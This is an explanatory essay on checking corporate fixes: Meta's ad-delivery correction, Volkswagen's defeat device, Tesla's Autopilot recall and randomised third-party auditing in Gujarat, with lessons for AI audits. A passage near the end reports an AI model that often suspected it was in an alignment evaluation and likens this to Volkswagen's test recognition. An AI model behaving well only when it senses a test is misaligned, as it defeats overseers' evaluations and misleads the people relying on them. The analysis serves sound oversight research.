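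A limit in percentage points also does little to protect small groups. Suppose the eligible views for a flat are 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 10% Black and 10% other. If Meta shows the ad to no Black users and gives their share to White users, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%, which meets the looser limit. The ad would fail the 5% limit, but after 2023 Meta could miss that limit on 39% of ads with more than 1,000 views.

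Meta measures sex and race separately, so an ad can also pass both tests while excluding people of a particular sex and race. If the eligible views are evenly divided by sex and by race, an ad shown only to Black men and White women, in equal numbers, has zero variance on both measures, yet no Black woman sees it. The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, national origin and families with children, which the VRS does not measure.

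### Large ads count the same as small ones

The coverage targets give every ad equal weight, whether it has 2,000 views or 2 million. Meta could therefore correct the ads with few views, leave the most-viewed ones alone and still meet the targets.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed 32,867 political ads from Meta's public library, with about 1.3 billion views. The 81% race target lets 19% of ads miss the 10% limit. Those ads would account for about 19% of the views if they were chosen at random, but 78.9% if they were the most-viewed ads. Views may be spread more evenly across housing ads than political ones, and nobody has shown that Meta favours small ads to meet the target.

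Guidehouse's results offer slight evidence that the failures were not concentrated among the largest ads. In 2024, 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 views met the 10% race limit, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300 views. But the upper category is very wide, and a failure among the biggest ads would barely affect its average. Meta's table listed the number of views for every ad, so Guidehouse could have checked the largest ads separately. The researchers recommend this check and separate coverage targets for small and large ads. Neither would need new access to Meta's systems.

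### Meta's case and the purpose of the target

Meta's strongest defence is that it did what it had agreed to do. *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022), a post on Meta's developer blog, described the aim as an audience that "more closely reflects the eligible targeted audience". The settlement also defines the task as reducing variance, and doesn't mention the number of people reached or the cost. By that standard, the VRS succeeded. According to ProPublica, Meta's civil rights head, Roy Austin, said publicly in 2022 that the company had also volunteered to apply the system to job and credit ads. Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 study.

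In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, its civil rights chief, Kristen Clarke, described a broader aim of making sure that the VRS "eliminates discriminatory delivery". A target that lets nearly a fifth of ads exceed the looser race limit cannot guarantee that. Ebadolahi goes further and argues that a fair system should increase access to housing, jobs and credit, so it should be judged on the number of people it reaches in each group. She also wants targets that do not depend on past ad delivery. Under the present target, someone who saw few ads last month counts for less this month.

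Meta could argue that some loss of reach is unavoidable, since the VRS directs ads to people who are less likely to click or cost more to reach. The researchers tested this with a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and comparing the total with a single $20 campaign using the VRS. In most of the 36 comparisons, the divided budget reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

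This is good evidence that Meta could do better, but it does not give regulators a finished replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views. Most advertisers also don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them by sorting users by estimated race, whereas the VRS now works from totals and does not receive any individual's race. Meta would probably object on privacy grounds. The Department could instead have kept the VRS and added a rule that it must not reduce the number of people an ad reaches in any group.

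Such a rule would need a comparison like the one the researchers made, because an ad's reach with the VRS doesn't show what its reach would have been without the VRS. Meta could switch the VRS off for a random share of housing ads and report the difference. The people who saw those ads would temporarily lose the correction, so the Department would have to keep that share small.

### After court oversight

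The settlement and the court's authority to enforce it were due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering May to August 2024. It lists none for the next five four-month periods, which ran through April 2026. The US Attorney's page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, was still dated 24 January 2025 a year later. Guidehouse may have continued to report to the Department privately.

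Neither side appears to have announced an extension, a final assessment or a plan for the VRS after June. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' web pages, found almost no change to Meta's help page on housing ads between 28 June and 1 August, but that page does not mention the VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the settlement no longer requires it to meet the coverage targets or pay a reviewer.

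Outsiders could still test whether the housing label changes who sees an ad. The 36 pairs of ads in the 2025 study had a combined budget of $1,440. If researchers ran the pairs again now and the labelled and unlabelled ads reached equally uneven audiences, Meta would need to explain why the label had not made delivery more even.

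## Volkswagen and Tesla, where regulators retested the fix

In two cases involving cars, regulators tested the company's fix themselves, whereas Guidehouse checked Meta's ad correction using figures that Meta supplied. Volkswagen offered a software update for its American diesel cars in December 2014, after researchers found that the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California's tests showed that the update had not solved the problem, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had been cheating. Tesla updated about two million cars from December 2023 to make drivers pay more attention while its Autopilot system steered. The US road-safety agency opened an inquiry into that update within five months and has apparently still not finished it.

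### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

US regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a group of gases that irritate the lungs, a car may emit. For the official test, a technician puts the car's wheels on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes the results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. On a real road, hardly anyone drives that exact pattern, and nobody keeps the steering wheel still for 20 minutes.

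The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in its notice of violation that Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the software ran the emissions controls at full strength. Otherwise it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

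Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this. Even 300 clean results would have been a false pass, as they would have been for the search engine that ignored opt-outs only in its voice assistant.

### Road tests in California

The first solid evidence came from a small research project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, asked West Virginia University to measure what European diesel cars emitted on American roads. The ICCT wanted to test two cars that clean their exhaust with a urea solution and one that traps NOx and then uses extra fuel to break it down. The university proposed several options with a budget of about $194,000 but received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

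Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it over set routes in California, on motorways, city streets and a hilly rural road. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit.

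Three cars are a tiny sample, but the study had two good comparisons. The BMW drove the same kinds of route with the same equipment, so hills, traffic and faulty instruments could not easily explain the Volkswagens' results. The two Volkswagens also met the limit on rollers at California's own laboratory, so each car's road results could be compared with its laboratory results, with only the way it was driven having changed.

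The researchers could not tell why the results differed. Volkswagen's cars might have had a fault that appeared only in real driving, and the company spent much of the following year offering regulators technical explanations of that kind.

### The recall that California retested

In December 2014 Volkswagen proposed a software update as the fix. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) let it go ahead with a voluntary recall, but CARB said it would test the updated cars. Cars.com's timeline, *VW Diesel Crisis*, draws on the letters the two agencies later sent to Volkswagen.

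CARB began testing in May 2015. On the road, an updated car emitted somewhat less NOx than before, but still far more than it should have. It also exceeded the limit on some of the official laboratory cycles. To find out why, CARB's engineers designed their own laboratory test that repeated one part of the official schedule. They found that the update made the car inject more urea at the start but too little later on, so its NOx emissions kept rising as the test continued.

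This design combined the strengths of road and laboratory tests. A road test shows that something is wrong, but traffic and weather change between drives, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The repeated cycle kept the laboratory's controlled conditions but departed from the schedule the software expected.

CARB gave Volkswagen the test results in July. None of the company's explanations accounted for them, and CARB and the EPA made it clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen could not legally sell those cars in the United States without certification. On 3 September, it admitted to both agencies that it had used a defeat device, the legal term for software that weakens emissions controls outside the test. It disclosed that three generations of its engines had a second set of settings meant to run only during certification, according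 to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

In the statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted that its employees had presented a 2014 software update to regulators as an improvement, although they knew it used the steering angle to recognise tests more precisely. Engineers had suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the emissions hardware.

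Asking Volkswagen for documents would probably not have revealed this. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to charges that included obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department. It also agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to be overseen by an independent monitor for at least three years.

In September 2015 CARB also told all carmakers that it would use enhanced tests on modern diesel cars. That November, CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it had screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger engines, using tests beyond the standard cycles. The EPA alleged that software in these engines kept emissions low until one second after the first stages of the official test would have ended. A tester could expose such a timer by driving for longer.

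CARB was also harder to satisfy the second time. In January 2016 it rejected Volkswagen's plan to recall the 2-liter diesels, partly because the company had not described its repairs in enough detail for CARB's engineers to evaluate them (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

### Tesla's update for inattentive drivers

Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car checks this by sensing movements of the steering wheel, and some models also have a camera pointed at the driver. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly urgent warnings and eventually switches Autopilot off.

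The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas using the system and emergency vehicles at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 that had too little data, happened with Autopilot off, were another driver's fault or were otherwise unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types. In 211 the car hit something in its path, in 145 it left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

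The agency's best evidence was how long the hazard had been visible before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports this for 109 of the crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

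These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which may have worked as Tesla designed them, since a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. A regulator that tested only whether the warnings sounded on time would have passed a control that did not measure attention.

Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed on 12 December, the company stated that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. The report also stressed that the driver is responsible for the car at all times. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, which would receive new software over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the update into five parts:

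| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise the steering had switched off | An optional setting that also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default on cars already sold |
| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and other controls | Drivers could still use Autopilot there |
| Drivers stopped paying attention just after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity |
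| Drivers were repeatedly inattentive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | Acts only after repeated lapses |
| Warnings were hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December and was installing the new software in cars at its factories by 7 December. It had been discussing possible changes with NHTSA since October, so it may have tested them with drivers beforehand. NHTSA later asked Tesla for evidence of any such tests, and for any estimate it had made of how many crashes each change would prevent.

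### What NHTSA found after the update

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall was wide enough and whether the repair works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the agency's reasons, including 20 crashes in updated cars and the results of its own tests.

At its vehicle research centre, the agency compared cars with and without the update while the cabin camera was covered. It found no difference in when the warnings began. The test is useful because a driver can easily cover the camera, and some of the recalled cars don't have one. But it was preliminary, and it didn't examine whether the new warnings were easier to notice or what happened when the camera had a clear view.

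NHTSA was also concerned about the optional setting. Before the update, a driver who nudged the wheel could switch off Autosteer while cruise control stayed on, so the car would hold its speed but no longer steer. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA had studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of Autosteer switching off. With the new setting, the same nudge switches off both features and the car slows down, so the driver can tell that something has changed.

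But the owner of a car already on the road had to find this setting in a menu and turn it on. NHTSA's testers could also change it while driving. If 5% of owners turned it on, and they drove much like the rest, it would prevent at most about 5% of these crashes, even if it prevented every one in their cars. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised Tesla for leaving part of the remedy off by default (Fortune, 2024). Drivers who know they are prone to this mistake may be the most likely to turn the setting on, but drivers who don't know are probably in more danger.

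Leaving the choice to owners has some justification, because a driver who is used to one set of controls may make mistakes if an update changes them overnight. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain its decision and to report how many cars had the setting on each week. Those figures are probably the easiest way to learn how much this part of the recall could have achieved.

Tesla had also changed how sensitive the monitoring was just after a driver switches Autopilot on. The agency did not say whether the change made the check stricter or more lenient. Either way, results from testing the December software would no longer have applied to the cars on the road. This is the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues describe in AI products.

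Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and NHTSA wanted to know why it had left them out. Including them would have meant accepting that they corrected a safety defect, with the legal duties that follow. The additional updates also made the recall harder to evaluate, because a fall in crashes could be due to any of the updates.

### Twenty crashes without a comparison group

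The 20 crashes prove that the update did not prevent every crash of the kinds NHTSA was worried about, but they don't show that it failed. The agency's own figures for an earlier period even make the update look successful:

| Type of crash | August 2022 to August 2023, before the update | December 2023 to April 2024, updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in its path | 68 | 9 |
| Left a slippery road | 92 | 6 |
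| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 216 | 20 |
| Rough monthly average | 17 | 4 to 5 |

On these numbers, crashes fell by about three-quarters. NHTSA did not make this comparison, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The last column leaves out cars that had not yet installed the update, and the agency described its count as preliminary. Some reports may also have been missing. Carmakers must report US crashes that involve driver-assistance systems, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) identifies numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crash.

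Regulators also need mileage to judge the fix, because if stricter warnings annoy drivers into using Autopilot less, fewer crashes will happen with Autopilot on even if each mile is as dangerous as before. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on in cars with the update, with Autopilot on in cars without it, and with Autopilot off.

Even with these figures, the comparison could be biased, because people who install updates promptly may drive differently from those who put them off, and older cars may get the software later. Tesla could have avoided this bias by sending the update first to a randomly chosen half of the cars.

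A trial of this kind would have been slow because crashes are rare. Suppose the two halves drive the same distance and have a and b crashes. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio between their crash rates is about

√(1/a + 1/b)

Under the same conventions as in the test for demotion in Google's search results, the trial can reliably detect an effect whose logarithm is at least 2.8 times this standard error. If the update halved the crash rate, the trial would need about 49 crashes in the group without it and 25 in the group with it, which would take about six months at the earlier average of 17 a month for all the cars. If the update cut crashes by 30%, the trial would need about 150 and 105 crashes, which would take a year and a half.

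Few regulators would let a company withhold a safety update from a million cars for that long. A two-week delay would be easier to defend, and long enough to measure something more common than crashes, such as how often drivers ignore the first warning or how long they look away from the road. This would show whether the update changed drivers' behaviour, but not how many lives it saved. The camera data would come only from owners who had agreed to share it, and they may be more careful than other owners.

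NHTSA's other approach was to work out how long each hazard had been visible and compare the actual driver with an attentive one in the same situation. This method does not need a second group of cars, and it can reveal a pattern of inattention in a few dozen crashes. It is less useful for judging an update, because it includes only drivers who crashed. If the update prevented half of these crashes, the remaining ones might look just as avoidable as before.

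The agency also had good reason not to rank carmakers by their number of reported crashes. Tesla's cars can report a crash automatically, whereas most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report them. Tesla's count could therefore be higher because it learns of more of its crashes. It still misses many, because its system mostly registers crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

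### The query in late 2026

By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts a car as repaired once the update is installed, even if the owner never turned on the optional setting.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 1 July 2024 to answer 17 sets of questions or face fines of up to $27,168 a day for each violation. The agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, which compiles the agency's data, still listed the query as open in April 2026, two years after it began. Other Tesla investigations have also been slow. In July 2026 NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking that it had opened in 2022, citing the low hazard it had found (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

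People have continued to post videos of Tesla drivers who seem to be asleep. In September 2026 Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transport secretary about 43 such videos that NBC News had found, 17 of them from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed, though the agency's May 2024 letter had already described its preliminary test with the camera covered. He also asked about poor visibility and drivers who use sunglasses or hats to interfere with detection.

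The videos are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many drivers they were drawn from, and some may be staged. But if even one is genuine, a driver can fall asleep in a moving Tesla without the car stopping him in time. A regulator could use the videos to choose its next tests, for example by having a driver on a closed track wear the same sunglasses or hold the wheel the same way.

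Some of the videos may also fall outside the query, because NHTSA's 2024 letter excluded Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which also obeys traffic signals and still requires an attentive driver. The agency is investigating that system separately, including in a probe it escalated in March 2026 over driving in poor visibility. If owners move from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving, a finding about the 2023 update will apply to less and less of the driving done in Teslas.

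The problem of comparison arises again in a newer query about Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025 so that they would stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA opened the query into this update on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew about had happened after the update was finished.

This proves that the update did not fully solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month in the three months before an update and 5 a month in the year after. Two-thirds of the incidents (60 of 90) would come after the update, even though it had halved the monthly rate. Waymo updated every affected car, so there are no cars without the update to compare. The agency could instead drive a Waymo car past a stationary school bus on a test track many times with each version of the software. This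 test would suit Waymo better than Tesla, because the result would not depend on how attentive a human driver is.

### What each kind of test can detect

| | Laboratory or track test | Road test | Crash data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | A change in one function under fixed conditions | Failures that appear in ordinary use | Harm to people |
| Typical speed | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Months or years |
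| Comparison | A legal limit, or the same car before the update | The same car in the laboratory, or another model on the same route | Similar cars without the update |
| Main weakness | The product may recognise the test | Conditions vary from one drive to the next | Rare events, missing reports and other changes |

Regulators can learn the most by combining these methods. CARB used road tests to confirm that the update had not worked, then returned to the laboratory to find out why. NHTSA first learned from crashes that drivers were not paying attention, then used vehicle tests to check one of the functions that was supposed to help.

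The methods only partly explain why the Volkswagen case took 16 months from the university's report to the company's admission, while the Tesla query remains open. CARB could compare each result with a legal limit of 0.07 grams per mile. NHTSA has no equivalent limit for attention, such as how long a driver may look away before the car must warn them. It therefore has to argue about whether the improvement was adequate, and Tesla can dispute both the measure and the evidence.

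CARB also measured exhaust gas, whereas NHTSA has to judge how people respond to a warning. A driver may pay more attention in the first week after an update and then get used to the new alerts or find a way around them. A one-day test with a professional driver cannot detect this, so the agency needs either a long study with ordinary drivers or Tesla's records.

The agencies also had different powers. Volkswagen needed a certificate before it could sell its next diesel models, so every month without an explanation cost it money. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting safety standards, and Tesla could keep selling while NHTSA investigated. NHTSA can seek another recall if it finds the update inadequate, but it must first build a case. An authority that can withhold approval until a control passes an independent test has much less need to prove how the company got it wrong.

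### Test recognition in AI models

AI models can also recognise tests, though usually nobody has programmed them to do so. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote software to detect a particular test, knew that it changed the cars' emissions and hid this from regulators. A model's suspicion can arise from its training without any such plan, and may not change how it behaves. In both cases, though, good behaviour during the test may not continue in ordinary use. Comparing the cases with and without suspicion would help only a little, because just 4% are without it and those may be unusual in other ways.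 It would be better to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, which is the kind of comparison that exposed Volkswagen, but the records of ordinary use are mostly held by the developer.

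## An experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

California's regulators measured Volkswagen's exhaust themselves. Authorities that lack the staff or equipment to do this often rely on outside auditors, and the company being audited usually chooses and pays them, as Meta did with Guidehouse. An auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the plants polluted less.

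### Readings just below the limit

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to file an audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false readings.

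Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

To find out, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points, without warning the plants. These are the results for particulates (fine dust in the smoke) at plants under the ordinary system:

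| Reading | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The most likely explanation for the auditors' readings is that auditors often skipped the measurement and wrote down a figure that would pass without attracting attention. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their cleaning equipment harder that day. That could explain why auditors' readings were lower, but not why so many fell just under the limit. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the rechecks found, even though clean plants didn't need false reports. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

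### The new system

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the ordinary one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
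3. Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

False reports of compliance fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some continued, since 39% of particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

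The most persuasive evidence comes from the 15 of 34 audit firms that worked under both systems at once in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement was therefore not simply due to more honest firms joining.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the ordinary system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons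 to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the Board. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over a limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

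The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in the group got all of them. A sample of 473 plants was too small to test the parts separately. There is some evidence on the bonus, which began a year later than the rest. When it started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, but not at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though another change that affected only those plants at the same time could also explain the jump.

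In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform across the state. Software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL, which does not say whether the rechecks and bonuses continued. In August 2025 India issued national rules that set the first formal criteria for certifying private environmental auditors, as Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors* reports. The legal information site TaxTMI adds that these auditors are assigned at random.

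### An auditor's calculation

A simple example shows why the parts work better together. Suppose an auditor is auditing a plant that exceeds the limit. A false report saves about 26,000 rupees in travel and sampling, by the researchers' estimate. The other figures in this paragraph are invented. A lenient auditor keeps the client for two more years, at a profit of 20,000 rupees a year, and an honest one loses it. Losing the licence would cost the auditor 500,000 rupees in future income. The chance of losing it is 1% under the ordinary system, but rises to 6% if colleges recheck a fifth of the readings and the Board bars 30% of the auditors they catch.

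| System | Gain from a false report | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant chooses and pays | 66,000 | 5,000 | 61,000 |
| The plant chooses and pays, with rechecks | 66,000 | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Random assignment and central pay, no rechecks | 26,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| Random assignment, central pay and rechecks | 26,000 | 30,000 | −4,000 |
| All of these and the accuracy bonus | 26,000 | 47,500 | −21,500 |

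The last row assumes that lying moves the auditor from the best-paid group to the worst-paid, at a cost of 17,500 rupees per audit.

In this example, neither rechecks nor random assignment is enough alone. Duflo and colleagues reason the same way about the real reform. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks, and without rechecks an assigned auditor could collect the fee without visiting the plant.

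The higher fee matters too, because an honest auditor would lose money at the old price, and a well-paid auditor has more to lose by being barred. A flat fee also gives the auditor no reason to prolong the work, unlike Bromwich's hourly rate at Apple.

Under the full package in the example, a plant could still offer a bribe, but it would have to pay more than 21,500 rupees. Under the ordinary system, it got the false report for the price of the audit. The researchers also warn that the effect might weaken over a longer period if the recheckers began colluding with the auditors.

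### Who pays for audits of platforms and AI developers

Much like Gujarat's old system, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to commission and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards: the fee can't depend on the result, the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, and no auditor can stay for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still filed false readings.

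*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X chose a different firm, FTI Consulting, which found serious gaps in how the platform had assessed its risks to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, as BDO's industry group had recommended.

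X seems to have changed auditors to get a more lenient one, although it may have had other reasons. FTI was not strict about everything, either. It concluded that X gave researchers the data access the law requires, while the Commission preliminarily found that X did not. The other platforms mostly kept their auditors, but that doesn't show the audits were rigorous, since a platform has little reason to replace a lenient auditor.

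The results of the platform audits have also become more favourable. In a benchmark by KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, or auditors may have become more lenient. Finding out which would require something like the rechecks in Gujarat.

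AI developers often pay their own auditors too. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) classes most outside audits of algorithms as paid for by the company being audited. It gives its highest grade for independence only when someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has enforceable rights of access. Brundage and colleagues found that organisations assessing the most advanced AI are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of funding this work, such as payment by insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. They recommended none in particular because there is so little evidence beyond a few exceptions such as the Gujarat experiment.

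Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, but only of risks they cover. If a search engine ignores an opt-out, the website owner bears most of the loss, and the search engine's insurer may never receive a claim. A levy or a regulator's fund is probably a better way to pay for audits of mandated controls.

### What a recheck would measure

The Gujarat reform depended on rechecks, which work only when there is something definite to measure. Readings taken from the same chimney with the same instrument should be similar, whoever takes them. But auditors may disagree about whether an opt-out is "effective" because they understand the word differently.

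In the platform audits, the company often defined the legal terms it was audited against. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation and that EY left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. For example, the law requires Facebook to handle some complaints in a "timely" way, and Facebook defined this as 72 hours. If 72 hours is too long under the law, an auditor can measure response times accurately and still miss a breach.

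The same problem affected a control that resembles Google's opt-out. Large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram had one, but it switched itself off when people reopened the app or website. Anyone with a phone could have discovered this in a minute, but EY's report did not mention it as a problem. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, an Amsterdam court ruled in October 2025 that the reset was a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users. Court of Appeal Amsterdam's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) records that the court had ordered Meta to make the choice persistent within two weeks, and that Meta appealed.

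An authority can therefore make much of an AI control checkable by replacing the general word with specific questions before the audit, such as whether the setting survives a restart or how many of 300 randomly chosen opted-out pages appear in the retrieval logs. The Gujarat result should apply best to questions like these. It applies much less to whether publishers have a fair choice, which the authority has to judge for itself.

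Even a precise question can have a different answer ten days later, because the developer may have updated the system. AI answers also vary by chance. If a control leaks 3% of the time, one honest auditor might find one leak in 100 queries and another might find five. A bonus for matching the recheck would partly reward luck. The authority could reduce both problems by having the auditor and the rechecker examine the same logs, or run many more queries on the same day.

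A recheck also adds little if it misses the same faults as the audit. This could happen when both use AI tools built on the same model, a risk that *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats as a separate kind of dependence. Suppose each tool misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1% of faults. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

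### Expertise and access

Companies know who understands their systems, which is the best argument for letting them choose their auditors. Wikipedia picked Holistic AI, a specialist firm, and Zornetta accepts that this may bring expertise the accounting firms lack, though she credits the accounting firms with established audit methods. A randomly assigned auditor might spend the first months learning how a search engine works. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial audits and suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

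But letting companies choose their auditors has not reliably produced that expertise. Holznagel found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms at platforms they audited, including YouTube, TikTok and LinkedIn. A regulator could still get expert auditors by approving a list of qualified teams and picking from it at random. EU rules already let several organisations combine their skills on one audit, provided each is independent.

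The list might be very short. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of the most advanced AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. Rules on conflicts of interest can shrink the list further. If four firms qualify and two have recently sold consulting to the company, only two remain in the draw. A company could remove a strict firm by hiring it as a consultant before the draw.

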